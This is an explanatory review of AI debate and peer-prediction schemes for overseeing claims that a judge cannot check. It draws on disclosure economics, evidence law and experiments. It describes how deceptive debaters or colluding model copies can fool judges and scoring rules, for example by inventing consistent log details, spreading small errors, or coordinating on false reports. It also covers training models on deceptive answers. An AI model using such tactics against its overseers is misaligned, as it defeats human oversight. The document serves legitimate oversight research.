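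Letting the questioner choose which answer to show can also hurt the honest side. An honest debater who words one answer in twenty badly will give at least one bad answer in a set of ten about 40% of the time, which the questioner can then show. In the version for human players, a teammate answers the same question. One reader of the team's write-up similarly worried that an opponent could ask something so hard to understand that two honest people would answer it differently.

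### The cat's eye

The cat-or-dog game, in which each debater may reveal one genuine pixel, shows why commitment works well when the evidence is available to the judge. In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice truthfully tells the judge that the photograph shows a cat, and Bob claims that it shows a dog.

Alice marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit that it is an eye, so he calls it a blade of grass in front of a playing dog. Alice replies that a blade of grass would extend to the top or bottom of the rectangle, so there would be green there. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, and then Alice reveals it and wins. She may not need to reveal it, because Bob could refute a false claim about a pixel's colour by revealing a pixel himself. If he lets her claim stand, the judge can treat it as true.

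If the judge cannot see the pixels, Bob can answer that there is green at the top of the rectangle. Alice denies it, and the judge is left with two complete, self-consistent descriptions, one of a cat and one of a dog in the grass. Bob will do better under questioning if he has imagined his dog more carefully.

The judge cannot inspect the log from 02:14. An accuser that invents an entry can also invent the file's name, size and destination, and put them all in its opening statement, which every copy of the system has read. Copies will often fill in any missing details in the same way. Cross-examination can expose a false computation because it must break a rule of arithmetic somewhere, and the judge knows the rules. No rule determines what the server had to record at 02:14, so the judge has no contradiction to find if the invented details are consistent.

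In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) leave lies out of their mathematical model of debate, reasoning that debaters gain nothing by lying if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test and penalize it. The judge in their model can test only one fact per debate, but that is enough to deter lying. A judge who can test no facts gives debaters no such reason to avoid it.

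Questioning could still help if inventing an account is harder than remembering one. Suppose an accuser who has really seen the entry always survives cross-examination, while one who made it up contradicts itself in 30% of debates. An accusation that survives is then 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as likely if there was a leak, so a judge who initially put the probability of a leak at 20% should raise it to 26%. If truthful accusers also contradict themselves in 10% of debates, the judge should raise it only to 24%. Experiments in which debaters argue about a text the judge cannot read give some idea of the real rates, but a liar that trains against cross-examination has a strong incentive to learn to contradict itself less often.

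### What a judge should conclude from a lie

Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of intelligent agents, argued in 2020 that catching one side in a lie does not show that the other side is right. If the accuser gives two different sizes for the stolen file, there may have been no leak, or the accuser may have added false details to a real one. A judge who reports an honest opinion should lower the probability of a leak, possibly by very little, and may then give no useful reward to the debater who found the contradiction.

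The alternative is to rule against the first debater who says something demonstrably false. Demski tested this rule on a dispute over the sum of a long list of numbers. One debater announces a total and refuses to explain it. The other, as debate theory requires, gives a separate total for each half of the list, which gives the opponent two more statements to attack. The rule therefore favors the debater who says least, unless the judge also penalizes a refusal to explain.

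Barnes and colleagues tell their judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so proving that one debater lied identifies the other as the winner. They don't claim that the assumption is always true, but they argue that if honest debaters beat liars under this rule, honesty is the best strategy, whatever the judge does when both sides lie. They concede that what the judge does in that case may still affect training. Early on, both debaters may be dishonest, and a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives neither credit for lying less. A reader suggested that the more blatant liar would usually make the first provable mistake, which would push training toward honesty, so long as judges did not reward quibbling over irrelevant details.

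Demski's objection is most serious when the evidence is hidden from the judge. In a dispute about arithmetic, the judge can trace an exposed lie to a step that settles the question, but in the log case the judge has only the exposed lie to go on.

### Why silence can force the evidence out

The instructions to the judges also covered silence. If both debaters accepted a claim, the judge was to treat it as true. For more than forty years, economists have studied when silence deserves that much weight. In their models, called disclosure games, an interested party has evidence that it can show or hide but cannot falsify.

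Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyzes a salesman who can withhold any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it, because of product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume that the missing data are very unfavorable. The salesman's best response is then to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year.

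The process is called unravelling, and an example with five used-car dealers shows how it works. Each has one car, and the cars are worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000. Each dealer also has a certificate that proves the car's value. If all five stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, $3,000, so the dealers with the $4,000 and $5,000 cars would do better to show their certificates. The remaining three cars are worth $2,000 on average, so the dealer with the $3,000 car shows its certificate too. That lowers the average to $1,500, and the dealer with the $2,000 car does the same. Only the dealer with the $1,000 car is still silent, so buyers know what that car is worth without seeing its certificate.

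Milgrom's buyer has to be shrewd enough to treat silence this way. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between parties cannot generally replace this shrewdness, but that the decision maker needs less prior knowledge and strategic sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. This favors debate, because its two sides have exactly opposed interests. If both sides hold the same certificates, each will show whatever the other hides.

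For the log, these results require evidence that a debater can hide but cannot fake. If the server signs its entries, an accuser who has read the whole log can win by producing a signed record of the leak, so failing to produce one is nearly conclusive evidence that none exists. If the entries are unsigned, each debater can claim the log contains whatever entry suits it, so neither needs to stay silent and a rule about silence never applies.

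### When a party may have nothing to show

Unravelling also requires the judge to know that the party has evidence. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that otherwise a party with bad evidence can pretend to have none, and a party that really has none cannot prove it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), in reviewing this work, notes that this inability is a common reason why unravelling fails.

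Suppose that a seller may hold an inspection report that puts a product's quality somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Half of all sellers have a report and half don't. If buyers gave silent sellers the benefit of the doubt and assumed a quality of 0.5, everyone with a report below 0.5 would hide it. The true average among silent sellers would then be about 0.417, so buyers would lower their estimate, and sellers with reports between 0.417 and 0.5 would now prefer to show them. The process stops at a cutoff t where a seller whose report shows exactly t does equally well by showing it or hiding it. With p for the probability that a seller has a report, the cutoff satisfies

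t = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × (t/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t].

The right-hand side is the average quality of silent sellers. Sellers without a report average ½, and those who hide one average t/2. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) give the general version of this formula in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*. When p = ½, the equation reduces to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Sellers with reports below 0.41 never disclose them, and buyers who understand this can do no better than to assume a quality of 0.41 for every silent seller.

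Solving the same equation for other values of p shows how slowly unravelling returns:

| Chance that the party holds evidence | Right estimate after silence | Share of silent parties who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 97% |

*Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes how, in Dye's model, parties disclose more evidence when they are more likely to have it. But even when the chance of having evidence is 99%, one in ten silent parties has none, and a judge who assumes that every silent party is hiding unfavorable evidence treats that one unjustly.

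Adding an opponent gives the judge a second source of evidence but does not necessarily make either party disclose more. Kartik and colleagues model two parties with opposed interests before the same judge. Each may or may not have evidence, and given the truth, what one has found is independent of what the other has found. If showing and hiding evidence are both free, each party uses the same cutoff for disclosure that it would have used alone.

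This changes when hiding or showing evidence is expensive. Hiding it may lead to fines, as when American regulators fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. When hiding evidence is expensive, each party discloses more than it would without an opponent. When showing evidence is expensive, each discloses less, and the judge can end up worse off with two opposed parties than with one. Private data are usually expensive to show, because a company that reveals a trade secret to win an argument loses the secret.

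Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat having no evidence as an infinite cost of showing it. This fits privacy well, since a hospital with no file behaves the same way as one legally barred from releasing its file, and an outsider cannot tell them apart. Bertomeu and colleagues also fitted their model to the earnings forecasts that company managers choose to publish. These included a good deal of bad news, which the classical models with a single fixed cost rule out. The pattern suggests that costs vary from firm to firm and that only the manager knows them. A judge who assumes that parties show only what flatters them would misread such disclosures.

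### Who loses when nobody proves anything

The judge needs a rule for deciding the contest when neither side can prove its case. Lawyers call this rule the burden of proof. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses Gaskins's description of it as "the law's response to ignorance" and his complaint that skilled advocates abuse it by arguing, in effect, that they are right because nobody can prove them wrong.

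In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) modelled an arbitrator who must set compensation using only what two interested parties choose to submit. The unravelling argument fails here because the arbitrator cannot verify how much each party knows. The arbitrator can still follow a simple rule based on how well informed each party is likely to be.

The burden of proof belongs on whichever side would probably have proof if it were right. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, the claimant can produce decisive proof 80% of the time. If it is false, the opponent can produce a decisive refutation 20% of the time. Both sides would therefore be silent 20% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false, so when neither produces anything, the judge should think the claim only 20% likely to be true. If the claimant could produce proof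 only 20% of the time and the opponent could produce a refutation 80% of the time, the same silence would make the claim 80% likely to be true.

Shin's later paper, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), compared this procedure with one in which the arbitrator investigates alone. Hearing two opposed parties was strictly better, even when the arbitrator was on average as well informed as they were, because a well-placed burden of proof lets the arbitrator learn from contests that seem inconclusive. This result is probably the best theoretical argument for keeping a critic when the critic can prove nothing.

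The rule works only as well as the judge's estimate of which side has which evidence. A court often has to guess. The operator of an AI debate may be able to estimate this more accurately, because the operator decides which files each debater receives and can record which ones it opens. It is harder to establish whether a debater understood the files it opened.

### What courts do about evidence they cannot see

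Evidence law has rules closely similar to all of these. The doctrine of adverse inference allows a court to presume that evidence a party destroyed or refused to produce was unfavourable to that party. Dye's exception explains why courts apply the doctrine cautiously. An American federal court may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. In the seller example, the court would first have to find that the report existed.

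The rule against hearsay addresses the log debate more directly. It generally bars a witness from repeating what somebody said outside court as proof that it was true, largely because the opponent cannot cross-examine the original speaker. A related rule requires a party who wants to prove what a document says to produce it or a reliable copy. An American court would often admit a routine server log but generally would not admit a debater's description of it. Such rules deliberately discard some information. Bull and Watson offer a model that justifies also excluding some relevant hard evidence, because hard evidence can mislead too.

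When a document is too sensitive for the other side to see, a court can inspect it in private, or *in camera*. In the overnight leak, a trusted person would open the log and tell the judge whether the entry is there. This works because it obtains the missing evidence, whereas cross-examination and the burden of proof are ways of managing without it. It is also too expensive to do for every debate in a training run. Occasional inspections might be enough if debaters cannot predict which cases the inspector will choose and the penalty for lying is large.

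Cross-examination has a mixed reputation among lawyers. John Henry Wigmore, the American authority on evidence, called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Critics answered that this claim rests on faith, and that a skilled questioner can make a truthful witness look like a liar. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, note that there is little evidence either way, and present a model that combines questioning witnesses with Dye's problem of hidden evidence.

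In one model, a plaintiff looks for evidence and may find one piece or two. If the second piece is damaging, the plaintiff can hide it. The defendant's lawyer chooses the questions most likely to make the plaintiff appear to have hidden something. For any given evidence, this questioning doesn't change the rate of wrong verdicts, because it replaces some errors in the plaintiff's favor with errors in the defendant's. But plaintiffs expect to win less often, so they put less effort into finding evidence, and verdicts get worse overall.

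The remedy is re-examination, in which the witness's own side asks the questions the other lawyer avoided. It clears some liars, but more honest witnesses, and for the same evidence, wrong verdicts are less common than with no questioning at all. The discouraging effect on the search for evidence remains, so the net result depends on which effect is larger.

Like the harmful version, the procedure that Barnes and colleagues designed lets the questioner choose one of about ten answers. The other debater can object, but has no separate stage in which to repair the damage. A rule letting that debater show the judge the remaining answers would add very little burden.

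### Which of the four kinds of claim the rules can help with

Rules about silence suit private data well, provided that somebody can show the data in a form nobody can forge. If both debaters hold the signed records, the debater whom the records favor will produce them. If only the claimant holds them, the claimant should bear the burden of proof, and the critic need only point out that the claimant has not met it. But these rules can also destroy the privacy they are supposed to respect. If an employer treats refusal to share a medical file as a bad sign, the healthiest employees will share theirs, then the next healthiest, and so on, as with the dealers' cars. An employer who wants to protect the files has to promise to draw no conclusion from a refusal, and so gives up any information the refusal would have provided.

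When someone claims that something doesn't exist, a critic who has found a counterexample has every reason to show it. The critic's silence is therefore evidence for the claim, in proportion to the chance that the search would have found a counterexample if there were one. Cross-examination adds little to this evidence. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a dishonest debater who claims that no string of bits has a certain property, then divides the possible strings into cases and claims that each case is empty. Copies of this debater can consistently answer "not here" to every question. The honest debater has a sound argument that such a string exists but doesn't know what it is, and so can only guess which half contains it at each division. After twenty divisions, the chance that every guess was right is about one in a million.

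Commitment is more useful for statistical claims about a fixed set of records, because the halving method depends on the claimant standing by every subtotal. But the critic still has to know which subtotal is false. Barnes and colleagues point out that a liar can spread a small error over many subtotals, so that each stays within the margin of error of the critic's own estimate. If the data contain eight errors and the critic has to choose halves at random, each choice leaves behind about half of the remaining errors, and after three choices only about one is left to find. Rules about silence help with a different kind of deception, in which a claimant runs ten studies and reports only the best two. The judge can hold the missing eight against the claimant if he knows that ten took place; otherwise, Dye's model applies.

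Rules of argument help least with forecasts. Cross-examination can expose incoherence, such as when one copy gives the company a 30% chance of defaulting before the end of 2028 and another gives it a 40% chance of defaulting before the end of 2027. But a debater who consistently answers 30% and 20% passes, whatever the company's real prospects. Nobody has evidence of the outcome itself, so p in Dye's formula is zero and silence should leave the judge's estimate unchanged, although silence about hidden accounts may count against the company that keeps them.

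## The view that honest reports can be paid for without knowing the truth

When an outcome won't be known in time to score a forecast, some economists and computer scientists propose scoring it against other people's reports. Each respondent's payment depends on how their report compares with the others. The aim is a rule that pays the most for honest reports even though the payer never learns the answer.

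Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 rules for paying for honest reports when the truth is unknown. They are meant for forecasts so distant that nobody may live to check them, the effects of policies that nobody adopted, and facts that only the respondent observed. The judge collects reports and pays for them without needing a critic to win an argument, so the result depends on the payment rule and on what the respondents know.

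### What agreement payments reward

The simplest rule rewards two people for giving the same answer. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish's 2004 computer game paired strangers at random, showed them the same image and rewarded them when their labels matched. The game was a cheap way to label images for machine learning. But as Lehmann points out, a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the partner probably can't tell one lynx from another. The rule rewards players for guessing what others will say, so they withhold what only they know.

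Probabilities suffer in the same way. Suppose a company is as likely to default on its debt as not, and two forecasters, Ana and Ben, each have a private clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Ana's clue points to default, so she believes that default is 80% likely. The judge scores her with a proper scoring rule but uses Ben's report in place of the outcome. Ana then earns the most by stating the average report she expects from Ben. His clue points to default with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, in which case he reports 80%. Otherwise he reports 20%. The average is

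0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608,

so Ana should report about 61%, although she believes 80%.

This calculation assumes that Ben is honest. If he shades his report to 61% or 39%, Ana's best report falls to 54%, and Ben's best response is then 51% or 49%. Each round of adjustment removes almost two thirds of the remaining distance from 50%. Eventually both report 50%, which everybody knew at the start, and the judge learns neither clue.

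An honest peer who knows more distorts Ana's report less:

| Independent clues the peer has | Ana's best report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 20 | 80% |

With 20 clues, the peer is nearly always close to certain of the right answer, so using the peer works almost as well as using the outcome itself.

A different problem arises if the peer sees Ana's report first. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives an example in which the first agent's clue leads it to believe the probability of an outcome is either 49% or 99%, while the second agent has almost no information of its own. Suppose the first agent believes 49%. If it reports 49%, the second reports nearly the same number, and the first scores −0.693 on a logarithmic rule, where zero is the best possible score. If it reports 99%, the second believes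 it and reports about 99% too, and the first scores −0.055. The lie scores better because the rule gives a higher score when two confident reports agree than when two uncertain ones do.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published a rule called peer prediction in 2005. The payer asks Ana only which way her clue points. Assuming she is telling the truth, the payer calculates how likely Ben is to give each answer, then scores that forecast against what Ben says. In the example, if Ana says "default", her answer counts as a 68% forecast that Ben will say "default", and if she says "no default", it counts as a 32% forecast that he will. If Ben is honest and Ana's clue points to default, she expects a Brier score of 0.78 for saying so and 0.65 for lying.

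However, if both always say "default", each earns 0.90 regardless of the clues. The payer must also know the prior probability and how reliable the clues are.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, removes the need for that knowledge. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The serum rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. The main part of the score for giving answer k is

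log(xₖ / yₖ),

where xₖ is the share of respondents who gave that answer and yₖ is the geometric mean of their predictions of that share. A second part rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose a large crowd has clues like Ana's and the company is in fact going to default. About 80% will answer "default". Those respondents predict that 68% of the crowd will give that answer, and the rest predict 32%, so the geometric mean of the predictions is 0.585. The answer "default" scores log(0.80/0.585), or 0.31, while "no default" scores −0.62. Honest answers have a higher expected score because a person's own clue is evidence about other people's clues. Ana expects her answer to be more common than people with the opposite clue think, so she expects the crowd's average prediction to underestimate it.

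### A market that settles on its own last report

Srinivasan and colleagues turn these ideas into a market that needs no outcome. It works as follows:

1. Agents arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and states its own probability.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability α.
3. When the market closes, the last report, r, takes the place of the outcome. All but the last k agents earn a score for how far they moved the forecast toward r.
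4. The last k agents receive a flat fee, whatever they reported.

An agent who moves the forecast from q₀ to q earns

r × log(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Raising the forecast from 50% to 80% earns 0.33 if the last report is 90%, and loses 0.50 if it is 30%. A designer who wants about 20 scored agents and chooses k = 6 would set α to 1/26. Each agent would then have a 21% chance of receiving the flat fee.

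The flat fee is there because an agent near the end could sway the last report, as in the example with 49% and 99%. The closing time is random because agents who knew they were near the end would have no financial reason to be careful.

The sequence also removes the incentive to hedge. The last agent sees Ana's report and takes it into account, so if she honestly reports 80%, she expects the last report to average 80%. She could still try to mislead the later agents, but their own clues would weaken the effect of a false report. If enough agents follow her, she loses more by lying than she gains.

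The proof rests on five assumptions:

- Agents are fully rational and care only about their average payment, and all of them know this about each other.
- They start from the same prior probabilities, and all of them know this too.
- Different signals lead to different beliefs, so later agents can work out from a report which signal its author received.
- Once the outcome is fixed, one agent's signal reveals nothing about another's.
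- Every agent's signal carries at least some minimum amount of information, and no signal is conclusive.

Given these assumptions and a large enough k, honest reporting is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which means that an agent at any point in the sequence who expects all the others to be honest does worse on average by lying. For clues that are right 80% of the time, the general formula gives k = 6.

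To use that formula, the designer must know how far apart the agents' possible signals are. Otherwise, the designer can only limit what a liar might gain, which takes many more agents when the signals are weak. Suppose the designer wants an agent's expectation of the last report to stay within one percentage point of the agent's true belief, whatever the agent says. Guaranteeing this requires 21 later reports with 80% clues and 149 with 60% clues.

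*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls the design a promising way to reward judgements that nobody can verify, but raises two worries. The last trader is extremely powerful because their report sets everyone's payment, and people who disagree about fundamentals don't start from the same prior.

### Copies of a model share their mistakes

For AI systems, the assumption of independent signals is the hardest to satisfy. An operator can easily run 64 copies of a model, but the copies share the same training and may be reading the same documents. If training gave the model a wrong estimate of how often such companies default, every copy has the same wrong estimate. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 64 reports is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

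A sequence of copies could do worse than a single copy. Suppose all of them have the same clue, which supports an 80% chance of default, but each treats the earlier reports as fresh evidence. The odds of default rise from 4 to 1 after the first report to 16 to 1 after the second, and the fifth copy reports 99.9%. The copies that pushed the forecast up earn money for it, even though they added no new evidence.

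Experiments suggest that shared mistakes are common among language models. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, polled models on five benchmarks. Polling was not consistently more accurate than a single answer, even with 25 times the computation. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which seems to describe the same research, reports that models often agree on the same wrong answers, and its tests included forecasting tasks. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), some groups of models that exchanged views became confident of false claims, and how the models were connected made little difference. Those models had at most 9 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently.

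These findings are evidence against treating agreement as proof, but they do not rule out every payment rule. The Bayesian truth serum, for example, rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. An operator can also make signals more independent by giving one agent the company's accounts, another its supplier contracts and a third its court filings. But models trained on much the same text might still misread all three in the same direction.

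The log from the overnight leak is a harder case. Every agent that has read it knows whether there is an entry at 02:14, so later agents add no new clues. The signal is also conclusive, which violates the fifth assumption. Each agent's report then depends on what it expects the others to say.

### Honesty is only one equilibrium

The theorem guarantees only that honesty is stable once everybody expects it, not that agents will be honest. Other patterns are stable too. If every agent in the market gives the same number regardless of what it knows, no agent can gain by being the only one to give a different number. Srinivasan and colleagues discourage this by paying agents only for moving the forecast, so those who repeat the agreed number earn nothing.

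The first agent is an exception, because it moves the forecast from its starting point. If the market opens at a 20% chance of a leak and everyone settles on "certainly a leak", the first agent earns log(1/0.2), or 1.61. If everyone settles on "certainly no leak", it earns 0.22, and neither payment depends on what the log shows.

Agents can also swap the labels, so that everyone reports 30% to mean 70%. One variant of the market scores each agent against the report made a fixed, even number of places later. Agents can then alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited payments, which is one reason the market's designers prefer scoring against a single last report.

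Training makes this problem worse. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its behavior alone, but when one model writes all the reports, each training update changes every agent at once. The copies could drift toward a shared story without communicating. Christiano's doubt that the truth would be the easiest story for two models to agree on applies more strongly here.

Lehmann makes a related criticism of a simpler design, an ordinary market that closes at a random moment and pays out at the closing price. He calls it "a bubble without a fundamental value", because traders have reason to care only about what later traders will pay. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty can be stable in their version, and the simpler market has no such proof. But the last report in their version is still an opinion, and agents who expect a false story to survive until the end will profit by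 repeating it.

The designers mention a strong remedy, putting k trusted agents at the end of the sequence. The agents just before them can then expect an honest reference, which gives them reason to be honest too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier agent. For the company's debt, the trusted agents could be human analysts with clues of their own. For the log, they would need independent information about its contents, which they would most obviously get by opening it.

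### Trials with people

Experiments with people have had mixed results, and Lehmann considers most of them weak. In 2014, Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly and showed them what each combination of reports would pay. The players soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth. Workers on fixed pay were more honest. But the experiment's design favored fixed pay because telling the truth took no effort and the repeated rounds gave players time to learn to coordinate.

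Karger and colleagues had more success in 2021. They gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks and either paid them a fixed amount, scored them on real outcomes, or scored them on how well they predicted the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusual accuracy. The last group did significantly better than the group on fixed pay and about as well as the group scored on outcomes. But the participants may well have believed that the superforecasters knew more than they themselves did, which is the favorable case in Ana's table. Scoring ordinary forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts might not work as well.

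Two experiments tested markets that settle on their own prices. In 2020, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij had people trade on the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-settling market was as accurate as a normal one. Very few participants passed a comprehension test on the rules, so they may not have noticed how the two markets differed. An earlier study by Slamka and colleagues had only 78 participants. Its self-settling markets did slightly worse than a normal one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

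Baillon, Peker and van der Zee ran a more informative experiment in 2025, because they explained the payments fully and required effort to get information. Participants guessed which of two boxes was the right one, and could do an extra, unpaid task to draw a marble from that box. People who bet on other participants' answers did more of these tasks than people on fixed pay, but fewer than people who bet on the right answer.

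Most tests of the Bayesian truth serum tell participants that honesty will earn them the most but don't explain the scoring. In one test, people said they would give away 77% of their earnings, while people who actually had to donate gave 44%. Those told that truthful answers paid more said they would give 47%. Lehmann calls this way of testing the intimidation method, because it tests whether people believe the researcher, not whether the serum works.

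He concludes that nobody can recommend these rules for practical use yet, mainly because respondents don't understand them. That objection may matter less for AI systems, which can learn from a reward without anyone explaining it. But the workers in the 2014 game also learned from their rewards, and they learned to coordinate.

### Trials on language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to long written answers. A small model, the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, then reads another model's answer to the same question and estimates the probability again. The second model's score is the increase:

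log P(target's answer given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The source is the model that receives the score, and the target is the model whose answer the expert predicts. The idea is that a model that understands a problem can help the expert predict both right answers and common mistakes, and that a misleading answer helps less.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favoring the one with the higher peer-prediction score in each pair, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet its scores worked better than the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion. In separate tests, direct judging did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the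 size gap was more than a hundredfold.

These are the most encouraging results for AI, but they depend on the questions and the choice of expert. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A hidden log is more like general knowledge than mathematics, because nobody can work out its contents by reasoning. Honest answers outscored deceptive ones on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on which models the researchers paired.

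The training experiment used four participants, only one of which was told to deceive. In another test, with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once deceivers made up at least half of the group. The scoring held up better against a deceptive majority with a much smaller expert, but Qiu and colleagues offer no guarantee against collusion. If one model writes all the answers and learns to deceive, every participant is a deceiver.

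In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum to train a 3-billion-parameter model against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. For each true-or-false question, the model produced 64 answers, each with a prediction of how often people would say "true". They used the serum to score the 64 answers against one another. After training, the share of answers that changed when a user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

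The effect was less reliable in four other models. Three showed only small changes on the same questions, in either direction. The fourth improved, but the researchers had to consult the correct answers to choose which version of it to keep, because the version their usual rule selected gave the same answer whether or not the user stated an opinion.

The theory also didn't explain some of the improvement. Rewarding only the predictions, and not the answers, reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full serum did. A variant with a stronger mathematical guarantee of honesty produced no significant reduction. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from the extra reward for rarer answers rather than from honesty being an equilibrium, though they can't rule out that the variant did worse because its reward was noisier.

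They also prove that if all the answers in a group follow the same rule, no rule scores higher than honesty in the limit of an infinitely large group. They treat 64 answers as an approximation and claim no guarantee for a group of that size. Even in the limit, a model that reverses every answer scores as high as an honest one. They expect training to stay near honesty because the model starts there and any mixture of honest and reversed answers scores lower. That reasoning would not apply to a model that already answers dishonestly.

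Their proof needs independent answers, and the 64 answers are independent only as samples of what the model believes, not as evidence about the world. That is enough for the serum to reward the model for reporting its belief when a user pushes the other way. But if the model wrongly believes that a company is sound, training with this reward would make it say so more consistently.

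## Private data: can a judge who never sees the source pick the right side?

Payment rules do little to help with the overnight leak. Researchers have tested whether debate is more helpful to a judge who cannot see the evidence. They give two debaters a document, withhold it from the judge, and count how often the judge picks the right answer.

A judge with neither the source document nor a critic does badly. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives the example of an answer about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The source puts the cost at $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly as much as $400 to $500. The answer contradicts this, but nothing in it looks wrong, so an AI judge that has not seen the source cannot catch the mistake. Feedback from such a judge can be worse than none, and the damage accumulates. Using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest did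 not solve the problem. If a judge does well without the source, the debaters must be supplying the missing information.

### Debates about stories the judge has not read

The early experiments used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, because nobody can guess an invented plot from general knowledge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, nineteen people at New York University, most of them from its debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Two debaters read a story of about 27,700 characters and defended different answers to a question about it. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes from the story. The website highlighted these quotes so the judge knew they were word for word. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either ended the debate or accepted a small penalty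 for another round.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and used both people and models as judges. The debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified. The researchers told the judges to trust only the verified ones.

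The table shows how often judges in the two experiments picked the right answer.

| Experiment and judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
| Khan and colleagues, language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

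For the language-model judges, debate closed about 62% of the gap between guessing and reading the story, while consultancy closed about 13%.

The New York experiment suggests why the opponent helped. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote that evidence. Judges also needed very little of the story. By the end of an average debate, they had seen 3.5% of it, or roughly 1,000 characters, compared with 5.8% in consultancy.

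Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive by having each model write 16 drafts and submit the one most likely to convince a judge. This made judges more accurate, but doing the same with consultants made them less accurate. Debaters did better when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models.

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy most clearly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone when everyone could see the same material.

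### What a verified quote gives away

These results support debate, but the evidence was only partly private. The judge had not read the story, but the website or the software could check any line that a debater quoted from it, so a dispute about the story could still end in a checkable step. If software compared each quoted line with the server's log, the accuser in the overnight leak could settle the argument by quoting the entry from 02:14. This check would serve the same purpose as the signed entries that Chiesa and colleagues propose.

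A liar cannot produce a verified quote of an entry that does not exist, so a verified quote has a likelihood ratio far from 1. The experiments therefore measure how well a judge decides from a small amount of genuine evidence chosen by two opponents. That is useful for an 800-page contract that nobody has time to read, but the experiments don't show what happens when the judge can never see any of the contract.

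The ability to quote the source also matters for claims that nobody backs with a quote. Consultants in the New York experiment quoted more text per round than the two debaters combined, yet judges still did worse with consultants. The researchers suggest that in a debate, a claim gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it, even if no quote supports it. But that reasoning holds only if the opponent could have quoted the story to refute a false claim. Without quotes, the judge is in the same position as in the log example.

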